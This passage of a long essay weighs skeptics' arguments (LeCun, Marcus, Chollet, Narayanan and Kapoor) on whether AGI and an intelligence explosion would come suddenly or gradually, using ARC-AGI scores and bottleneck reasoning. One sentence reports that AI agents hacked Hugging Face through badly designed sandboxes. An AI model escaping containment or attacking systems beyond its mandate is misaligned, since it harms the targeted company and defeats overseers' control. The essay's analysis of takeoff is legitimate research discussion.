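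### Progress in many fields at once

LeCun made the argument most recently at a press event in Seoul on October 12, 2026. He said that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule over humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This fits his older view that intelligence is a collection of skills, not a single quantity. A machine can be ahead of people in one skill and behind in another, so there may be no clear moment when it overtakes them.

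This argument, unlike the one from missing parts, would hold even if language models succeeded. It's a good reason to doubt that everyone will agree on when AGI arrived, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because many skills can improve together if they share a cause.

LeCun's own theory leaves room for sudden progress. In the 2022 paper, he suggests that people and animals have a single world-model engine in the brain, which they reconfigure for each task, so that what they learn in one situation helps in others. His proposed machine has the same design, so a much better engine might improve its driving, cooking and laboratory work within the same few months.

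Something like this has just happened within mathematics. On October 6, six days before LeCun spoke in Seoul, OpenAI released one model's results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. This shows that progress in many areas needn't come one area at a time. It doesn't show that all human skills could advance together, because number theory and geometry are closer to each other than cooking is to driving.

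### LeCun's answer to the results in mathematics and software

In Seoul, LeCun made an exception for these results. He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated. He had earlier told Manyika that a computer can check programs and proofs, while a person has to grade most other answers.

This is a reasonable answer, and it doesn't affect his complaint about the physical world. It fits less well with his 2022 claim that such models were capable of only very limited forms of reasoning. According to Leech and colleagues, only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most were general proofs, and each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

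LeCun can reply that systems which search and grade themselves are no longer pure language models. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the scaling thesis, which includes reinforcement learning. He rejects that wider thesis too. On The Information Bottleneck, he included new reinforcement-learning tweaks among the things that are "never going to work" as a path to superintelligence.

He has been just as unmoved by what AI can do with software. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun responded to a question about recent incidents, including a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. He was addressing what the agents were trying to do, and said little about how quickly they became able to do it.

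The exception for mathematics and software also creates a problem for LeCun's forecast. If AI improves fastest where it can check its own work, a good world model could bring the same kind of improvement to physical tasks. A robot could try a thousand ways of loading a dishwasher in simulation, score the predicted results and learn from the best ones. Training would tend to exploit any errors in the model's predictions, but if the predictions were good enough, the model would provide the automatic grading that he says most fields lack.

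## Gary Marcus: a hybrid method that would be far cheaper than language models

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor at New York University. He and LeCun have often clashed in public, but they agree that scaling alone won't produce AGI. LeCun wants to build a network that learns to predict the world. Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need to be combined with an older kind of AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules. He calls this combination neurosymbolic AI.

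Marcus has made many forecasts about when AGI will arrive but has said little about how suddenly it will happen. He hopes for a method much cheaper than language models, and the possibility of such a method is one of the main reasons other people expect a sudden jump.

### What symbols add to a network

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus describes neural networks as good at learning but weak at generalizing, and symbolic systems as the reverse. Suppose someone trains a small network with four inputs and four outputs to copy binary numbers, but shows it only even ones, which always end in 0. The network soon copies these perfectly. If it is then given 1011, it will almost certainly output 1010, whereas a person would answer 1011.

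This happens because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The last input was always 0, so training never changed its connections, while the last output learned to always produce 0.

A symbolic program could use the rule *y* = *x* instead. The variable *x* can hold any number, so the rule works for 1011 even if nobody has tried it. But the program can't read a photograph of a handwritten 1011. In a neurosymbolic system, a network turns the photograph into digits and the rule copies them.

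Modern networks avoid this failure. A network that uses the same connections for every digit would copy 1011 correctly, and language models reuse their connections in much the same way. Marcus claims that the weakness returns wherever examples are scarce. His 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, gave the example of driverless cars, which handle common situations well and rare ones badly. Weeks earlier, a "summoned" Tesla had crashed into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport.

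In June 2022, Marcus replied to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* He gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift, compared with Alexander's 60%, and an 80% chance that symbols will be part of the solution, compared with Alexander's 34%. He gave a less than 20% chance that existing kinds of network could reach AGI through scaling alone.

### What Marcus has said about speed

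Most of Marcus's statements about the future concern dates. In 2022 he told VentureBeat that "things might change in fifty or even twenty years." According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he now thinks AGI needs better world models, reasoning about time and space, and a way to extract structured knowledge from raw data, which will take at least a decade. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quoted his response to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Marcus disagreed with Coxon "around timing" but found the account of the leading labs plausible.

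Marcus came closest to discussing speed in May 2025, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. AI 2027 describes five AI agents, each far better than the last, with the third arriving three months after the second. He objected that very few major advances go from conception to full use in even six months, and that the scenario never explains how anyone builds the later agents. He added that companies can generate endless mathematics problems for training, but nobody knows how to do the same for questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones.

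These are reasonable objections to the idea of a rapid series of leaps by language models and their descendants, but they don't apply to a method that needs far less data.

Marcus also tried to calculate how unlikely the scenario was, supposing that it needs eight steps, each with an independent 5% chance. The chance of all eight would then be about 1 in 26 billion. But the steps aren't independent, since an AI that is great at AI research would make later advances more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 1%. That is also the chance of only one scenario, and AI could arrive suddenly in many other ways.

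Marcus's best argument for gradual progress is in his letter to Musk. He thought AGI would need a collection of techniques that nobody had fully integrated, and that seven years might be too short to invent them and get them into production. He also compared building complex cognitive systems to whack-a-mole, because fixing one fault often creates another. This goes further than LeCun's list of missing parts, since it suggests that AI would still improve slowly after researchers had all the parts.

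However, Marcus partly blamed the whack-a-mole problem on deep learning, whose systems are so hard to interpret that engineers can't debug them like ordinary programs. A hybrid that relied more on readable rules should be easier to fix, so his own remedy would remove some of the difficulty that he expects to slow AI down.

None of this is a prediction that AGI will arrive gradually. According to a note to his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus worries about rapid technical progress if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he described language models as a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like. The metaphor suggests that AGI will follow, but it is too weak to support a forecast.

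### Why a cheaper method could cause a jump

In June 2026 Marcus predicted that some form of AI, probably neurosymbolic, will be far more economical and data-efficient than language models. There is some early evidence for this. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival. He adds that the hybrid was built for one purpose, whereas AGI would need a system that can work out for itself what each situation requires.

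A more extreme example, AlexNot, uses no neural network. Case and Danger present it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as a program that searches for short rules to explain a set of examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, for $0.000035 each. The top three contest entries of 2025 scored about the same on a different set of puzzles, but cost over 5,000 times as much. Combining AlexNot with the previous year's best neural entry raised the score to 31.53%. But AlexNot alone still failed on most of the puzzles, and its cheap method may not extend to the harder ones.

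But suppose Marcus is right and a general method needs only a hundredth of the computing power of a language model with the same abilities. A company whose data center could train one such language model could then train a hundred of the new systems, or train one with a hundred times the computing power. If computing power normally triples every year, that is like getting about four years of growth at once. This is the overhang described earlier, and Steven Byrnes argues for a sudden jump from a similar premise.

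A system that could learn a job from a few examples would also speed up progress, because its developers wouldn't have to spend years collecting millions of them. Marcus thinks driverless cars, language models and household robots all fail on rare cases for the same reason: they can't reason about what they haven't seen. If he is right, a method that solved this problem might improve all of them within a short time.

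Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is also betting that there is another architecture to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs." Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, from early 2026. Transformers are the network design behind today's language models, and they replaced LSTMs, an older design. Altman suggested using AI to help find the new architecture.

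Marcus took this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI, but Altman could expect a big improvement without thinking AGI depends on it. By September, Altman was saying that a short path to superintelligence "may happen." It matters more to the question of speed that a company with enormous computing power is looking for a single discovery of this size, because it could start using one as soon as it found it.

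A method that is cheap to run could still develop slowly if people have to write its rules by hand for medicine, then law, then plumbing, because spare computer chips wouldn't speed up that work much. Marcus wants a system that learns its own structured knowledge from raw data, and he counts this among the breakthroughs that AGI still needs. The hybrid approach might therefore progress slowly for years, then speed up sharply once someone works out how to build such a system.

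### Has the hybrid already arrived?

Marcus has also argued that the change of paradigm is under way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a language model inside a larger program that controls what it does. After the source code leaked, Marcus found a 3,167-line component at its center. He described much of it as one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026). He called Claude Code neurosymbolic, wrote that "the paradigm has changed" and claimed vindication. He had already counted AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and tools that let a chatbot run code as neurosymbolic.

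If this is the new paradigm, it is arriving gradually. Companies add a code interpreter one year and a better control program the next, and each product is somewhat better than the last. By the same standard, the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also a neurosymbolic achievement, because Claude helped find it and Lean, a symbolic program, checked it. On this view, AI would keep improving quickly, but no unknown method would suddenly overtake everything else.

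This makes "neurosymbolic" very broad, because nearly all software contains IF-THEN rules. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess." The scaling thesis, as defined at the start, already allows for ordinary engineering around a language model, so someone who believes in scaling could accept everything Marcus says about Claude Code and dispute only the label.

Claude Code also relies on a large, expensive language model for most of its ability, so it isn't the cheap system Marcus predicted in June. Today's hybrids have spread gradually, but they haven't made AI a hundred times cheaper. Either they are the new paradigm and it hasn't brought those savings, or the new paradigm hasn't arrived yet. Marcus can consistently expect a much cheaper kind of hybrid later, since he calls neurosymbolic AI only the start of a longer journey. But the gradual spread of today's hybrids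 is little evidence of how that cheaper kind would arrive.

### Marcus's predictions and bets

In the 2022 letter, Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to do five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage at most two, but Musk didn't reply. Marcus later specified that a single system had to do the tasks.

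Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Task | Level | Among the 2022 predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Yes |
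| Write short biographies without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Expert | No |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Top of the field | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Top of the field | No |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Top of the field | No |
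| Turn proofs into checkable form | Top of the field | Yes |

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to make sense financially. The bet is also hard for him to win, because an AI that can do all six of the easier tasks must still do two of the four hardest.

Forecasters distinguished between the two lists. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed milestones before 2030.

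As of September 2, 2026, Marcus still put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero," in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. This seems too low now, at least for proofs. The bet's clarified test requires converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that test, but after a Lean proof of that size, it's hard to believe that converting ordinary papers into Lean is still far out of reach.

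The results of some other tasks depend on how strictly the judges read words like "reliably" and "bug-free." METR's 27-hour time horizon, for example, requires success only half the time, which isn't what most people mean by reliable. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly count as a discovery with "little or no human involvement," because Alpöge steered the search. Marcus could easily win the bet while losing several individual tasks.

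### What missed deadlines tell us about takeoff

Marcus has a good record against the most optimistic forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. That deadline has passed, and Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

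Such failures are evidence against AGI arriving soon through language models, but they are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because a missed deadline is mostly evidence about the predicted date. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that common claims about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of speed and scale.

Suppose someone thinks AGI will come from a method nobody has found yet, with a 70% chance of arriving gradually and a 30% chance of arriving in a jump. Musk's 2025 deadline was about equally likely to fail in either case, so its failure should leave the odds at 70 to 30. The same is true of any number of missed deadlines, as long as they were equally likely in both cases.

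Marcus's examples of slow progress are more useful. People expected driverless cars everywhere by 2017, but when he reviewed AI 2027, they were running in only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Turning an impressive demonstration into a reliable product can take a long time, which is a reason to expect gradual effects. That reason is weaker for a method that handles rare cases well from the start, which is what Marcus hopes for.

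Marcus losing his bet with Brundage would support a gradual arrival better than winning it would. A loss would suggest that language models, with the tools now attached to them, had come close to AGI along a path people had watched for years. If Marcus wins because the missing method still doesn't exist, nobody will have seen how fast that method improves.

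## François Chollet: why an intelligence explosion is implausible

François Chollet created Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, and spent nine years at Google, then left to found a company. In an August 2024 talk, described in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that language models can't scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes.

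In late 2017, François Chollet published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay arguing that AI won't improve itself so fast that it leaves people far behind. OpenAI released its first GPT model the following year, so doubts about scaling language models can't have been the reason for the essay. Since then, AI systems have made some of the field's most abrupt jumps on tests that Chollet designed, and he has started looking for a kind of AI that would remove one of the main things slowing progress.

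### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program might only show that its programmers are intelligent. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and probabilities, his formula is roughly:

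intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, and experience is what it learns about the task during training. Generalization difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the task goes beyond what training covered.

Suppose two programs end up equally good at a new board game. These numbers are made up:

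| | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 990 | 0.0005 |
| Program B | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 0.005 |

B is ten times as intelligent as A on this game, because it needed a tenth as much information to get equally good. But if A has practiced so much that few positions are new to it, the game's difficulty for A might be only 0.05, and B would be a hundred times as intelligent.

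Chollet therefore defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than the definition used so far, because an AI that could do every job after training on a million examples of each wouldn't qualify.

### Intelligence depends on its situation

Chollet began his 2017 essay by denying that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He inferred that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain, because its body and surroundings would have to develop too. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

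The theorem is true, but it has little bearing on the real world. Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with tails, so a method that has to do well on every possible sequence can't do better than guess, but anyone watching the coin would still bet on heads. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Chollet's use of the theorem "not a promising sign."

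Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he founded. On this point he used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a 151/227, or about 67%, chance of heads on the next flip. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a program that always answers 73%. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. Some minds can be much more general than others even if none is perfectly general, and people needn't be the most general.

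Chollet is still right that any mind needs some experience of a new situation. Yudkowsky replied that three days might be enough. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had just taught itself Go in that time and become far better than any human player. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and an AI can't learn to run a hospital that way. How much experience a general AI would need is an open question, and Chollet's definition of intelligence was designed to measure that amount.

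### The environment limits what a mind can do

Chollet argued that the bottleneck on human achievement is our environment rather than our brains. If brains were the limit, people with extraordinary IQs would lead extraordinary lives and solve problems that everyone else thought impossible, but mostly they don't. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI placed in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

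Aaronson suggested von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky made the better point that even Einstein's brain was neither 100 times larger than average nor 10,000 times faster. Human brains all have nearly the same design, so we can't learn much about a mind with a different design from the differences between people, just as no one could have predicted the Moon landings by studying only the differences between chimpanzees.

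Chollet's example of the gifted hunter-gatherer also counts against his argument about AI. That person lacked books, teachers and laboratories, whereas an AI built now would start with the internet, the scientific literature and a data center. If environment matters as much as Chollet thinks, such an unusually good one should help the AI considerably.

### Science already improves itself

Chollet's best argument is that recursive self-improvement is nothing new. Science produced computers and the internet, which scientists then used to do more science. If such loops led to explosive progress, it should already have happened in science.

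In an interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet said that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. He cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries and found no upward trend. Chollet thinks this is because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run. He calls this "exponential friction" and expects AI that does AI research to face it too. He added that this was an intuition and that he wasn't trying to prove anything.

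Linear progress can be very fast, though. Suppose each discovery takes twice as much effort as the one before. If total effort doubles every twenty years, a discovery comes every twenty years. If AI researchers then make it double every six months, a discovery comes every six months. Progress is still linear and the friction is just as bad, but discoveries come forty times as often.

Chollet had written that no complex real-world system could grow exponentially, but Yudkowsky objected that world output has done so for a long time. He also thought that human science is slow for reasons that needn't apply to AI. For example, every new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning, while a trained AI can be copied. He guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold, without giving them faster computers, might speed up progress fiftyfold, which is still an enormous gain even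 though bottlenecks would remove 95% of the speedup.

Chollet also told Fridman that he thinks spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because the scientific community expects linear progress. This undercuts his own argument. If he is right, the historical record mostly reflects how much effort people chose to put in, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if effort suddenly grew much faster than anyone had planned.

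Recent mathematical work supports Chollet on the most extreme scenario, in which self-improvement sends capability toward infinity by a fixed date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that this is harder than recent economic models suggest, because each round of improvement takes time. If every AI takes six months to build a successor twice as good, growth is only exponential. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds have to keep getting shorter. Rounds of 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on would add up to 24 months, but training runs and experiments can't keep shrinking toward zero forever.

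However, growth in AI capability doesn't have to be infinite to be worrying. Doubling every six months for five years makes an AI 1,024 times as capable, on whatever scale the doubling refers to. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, is already some evidence that friction doesn't always cancel out extra effort.

### The essay doesn't depend on language models

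Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion don't depend on how AGI is built. Whether the first AGI was a giant language model or came from a method nobody has thought of yet, it would need experience of new situations, depend on its environment, and find research harder as the easy discoveries ran out. Someone who believes in scaling could therefore accept the whole essay, and a skeptic of scaling could reject it. Chollet doubts both that scaling will lead to AGI and that AGI will cause an intelligence explosion, but he didn't derive one doubt from the other.

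The essay is also mainly about what happens once AI can improve itself, and it gives little reason to expect AI to *reach* human level gradually. Chollet's benchmarks are better evidence for that than his arguments.

### What an ARC puzzle involves

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition of intelligence in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red," turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

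ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions an AI uses with the number people needed on their first try, so an AI that wins by blind trial and error scores badly.

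### How the scores moved

For years, scores barely improved. The best program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten rules. Pure language models grew enormously over four years but only went from 0% to 5%. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI tested o3, one of the first language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, known as reasoning models. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Chollet calling this a "step-function increase."

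The later tests fell faster:

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 contest | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 contest | 91% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 63% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 99.9% with different software, which let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the other software.

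### Does this record look gradual or abrupt?

In less than six months, AI went from failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 to beating most people at it. But for several reasons, the scores exaggerate how suddenly the models themselves improved.

One reason ARC-AGI scores can jump is that the designers choose puzzles that current AI can't do. Scores on any such test start near zero and will climb steeply if AI ever masters it. ARC-AGI-3 probably adds to this effect because its later levels build on earlier ones. A player with a 50% chance of passing each of six levels passes all six about 1.6% of the time, while a player with a 90% chance per level does so 53% of the time. The real scoring gives credit for individual levels, which weakens the effect, but a moderate improvement in reliability can still look like a leap.

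The software around the model also matters a great deal. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model.

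So the model was more capable than its official score suggested, and the underlying progress was smoother than the table suggested. This isn't very reassuring to anyone worried about a jump without warning, because people who relied on the standard score of 8% would have thought this kind of ability was still far away, when it only needed a better program around an existing model.

The winning methods also suggest gradual progress. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 76% on ARC-AGI-3's, and attributes its success to many complementary choices rather than any single component. This is the sort of progress that LeCun and Marcus expect. Yet the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 67 percentage points in a year. Progress that depends on many components can still be fast if many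 people work on all of them at once.

It is less clear how much the scores reflect intelligence in Chollet's sense. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that leading models have probably trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's numbering of the colors without being told it. Some of the rise in scores would then come from training on similar puzzles rather than from greater intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the benchmarks may measure talent for one kind of puzzle. Such training is less useful for ARC-AGI-3, since its hidden games differ a lot from the public ones, but it is still a set of games on a grid.

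Even with these caveats, o3 is hard to explain away. Years of growth in ordinary language models had barely raised the score on ARC-AGI-1. A change in training method then raised it most of the way to the top in one step, and by Chollet's own account this was a new ability.

### Chollet's timeline

In 2024 Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met a truly new task and adapted on the fly. GPT-6 Astra's results come close to that, at least for games.

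Reasoning models are awkward for Chollet's position whether they count as scaling or as a new paradigm. Under the definition used here they count as scaling, which means scaling has gone much further than he expected. The foundation's description is closer to a new paradigm, but in that case the last new paradigm raised the score on his own test from 5% to 87.5% within months, which gives little reason to expect the next one to arrive gradually.

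His timeline has also become much shorter. In the 2017 essay, he imagined superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries." In a March 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, he said AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of the interview, he thinks AI progress is inevitable but needn't make people obsolete, because people who know a field well can get the most out of the tools.

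Each numbered ARC-AGI test measures whatever gap is left, which makes the remaining path sound step-by-step, but each version has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if the software that keeps a model's reasoning is allowed. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which AI would also need to do to find a new paradigm by itself.

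### What Ndea's learner would mean for speed

Chollet now works on that new paradigm at Ndea, which he founded with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize. Ndea wants a system to look for the shortest program that explains the data, rather than adjust the numbers in a neural network, on the theory that short explanations are more likely to hold in new cases. For the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, "keep doubling" is a short program that also gives the thousandth term. Such a system should need far less data than a neural network. Chollet puts the chance of success at around 10 to 15%.

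Small systems have already done surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it beat many large language models. However, that network learned only ARC puzzles, and a general learner is much harder to build.

If Ndea succeeded, its learner would be a strong candidate for causing a sudden jump, as would the method Marcus hopes for, because developers would no longer have to wait for so much training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without preventing it. With a learner like Ndea's, the shortage might hardly slow it at all. A firm that can record 1,000 examples of a job each day would need almost three years to collect a million. A learner that needed only a hundred, as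 a human trainee might, would have enough on the first morning. Once one copy had learned the job, every other copy could have the skill too.

Chollet also suspects that the core of an AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. Finding that code could take decades, but once someone had it, a small team could rewrite or improve it in months. Anyone with a copy could run it in existing data centers.

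The main technical reason to expect slower progress is the amount of computing the search requires. There are about a million programs 20 binary digits long and about a trillion 40 digits long, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Ndea is working on a method called symbolic descent, meant to find short programs without brute force. If it works only a little better than brute force, the system might learn from very few examples but need an enormous amount of computing. It would then improve only as fast as chips and search methods did.

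Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia* describes Ndea's goal as AI that keeps improving by itself with "no bottlenecks in sight." In 2017 Chollet argued that there is always another bottleneck, and he may still be right. If data stopped being a bottleneck, the next one might be computing power, laboratory experiments or the willingness of firms to change how they work. But identifying possible bottlenecks doesn't show how long any of them would last, and companies have already spent heavily on expanding computing power.

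## Narayanan and Kapoor: slow adoption whatever the capability

Chollet's bottlenecks mostly slow research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the bottlenecks that matter most come later, when people try to put AI to use. In April 2025, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal," they expect it to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

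Their argument is mainly about AI's effects rather than its capability. It would apply even if language models reached AGI next year, so it doesn't require doubt about scaling. But it depends on people continuing to decide how organizations use AI, and very capable AI could remove some of their reasons to keep making those decisions.

### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and list roughly these speed limits:

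| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models still make unreliable products |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

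The first speed limit is the only one that applies to AI research itself. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field is now crowding around the transformer in the same way. They point to an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. Crowding could delay a new paradigm, but the paradigm could still improve quickly once researchers took it up. If anything, crowding adds to the overhang that a new method could use.

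Driverless cars illustrate the second limit. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of driverless cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. This loop took over two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn through repeated crashes. Employees also never write down much of the knowledge an organization relies on, so AI may have to learn each trade, and sometimes each firm, separately.

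Reliability still lagged behind accuracy in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan described his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. For example, two AI agents could each process 70% of invoices correctly but differ in reliability. If one always succeeds with seven common types of invoice and always fails with three others, a firm can give it only those seven types and leave it unsupervised. If the other fails at random on 30% of every type, somebody has to check every invoice it processes.

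In high-stakes work, safety concerns can delay adoption for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, in order to make decisions about them. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. The company Epic developed a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

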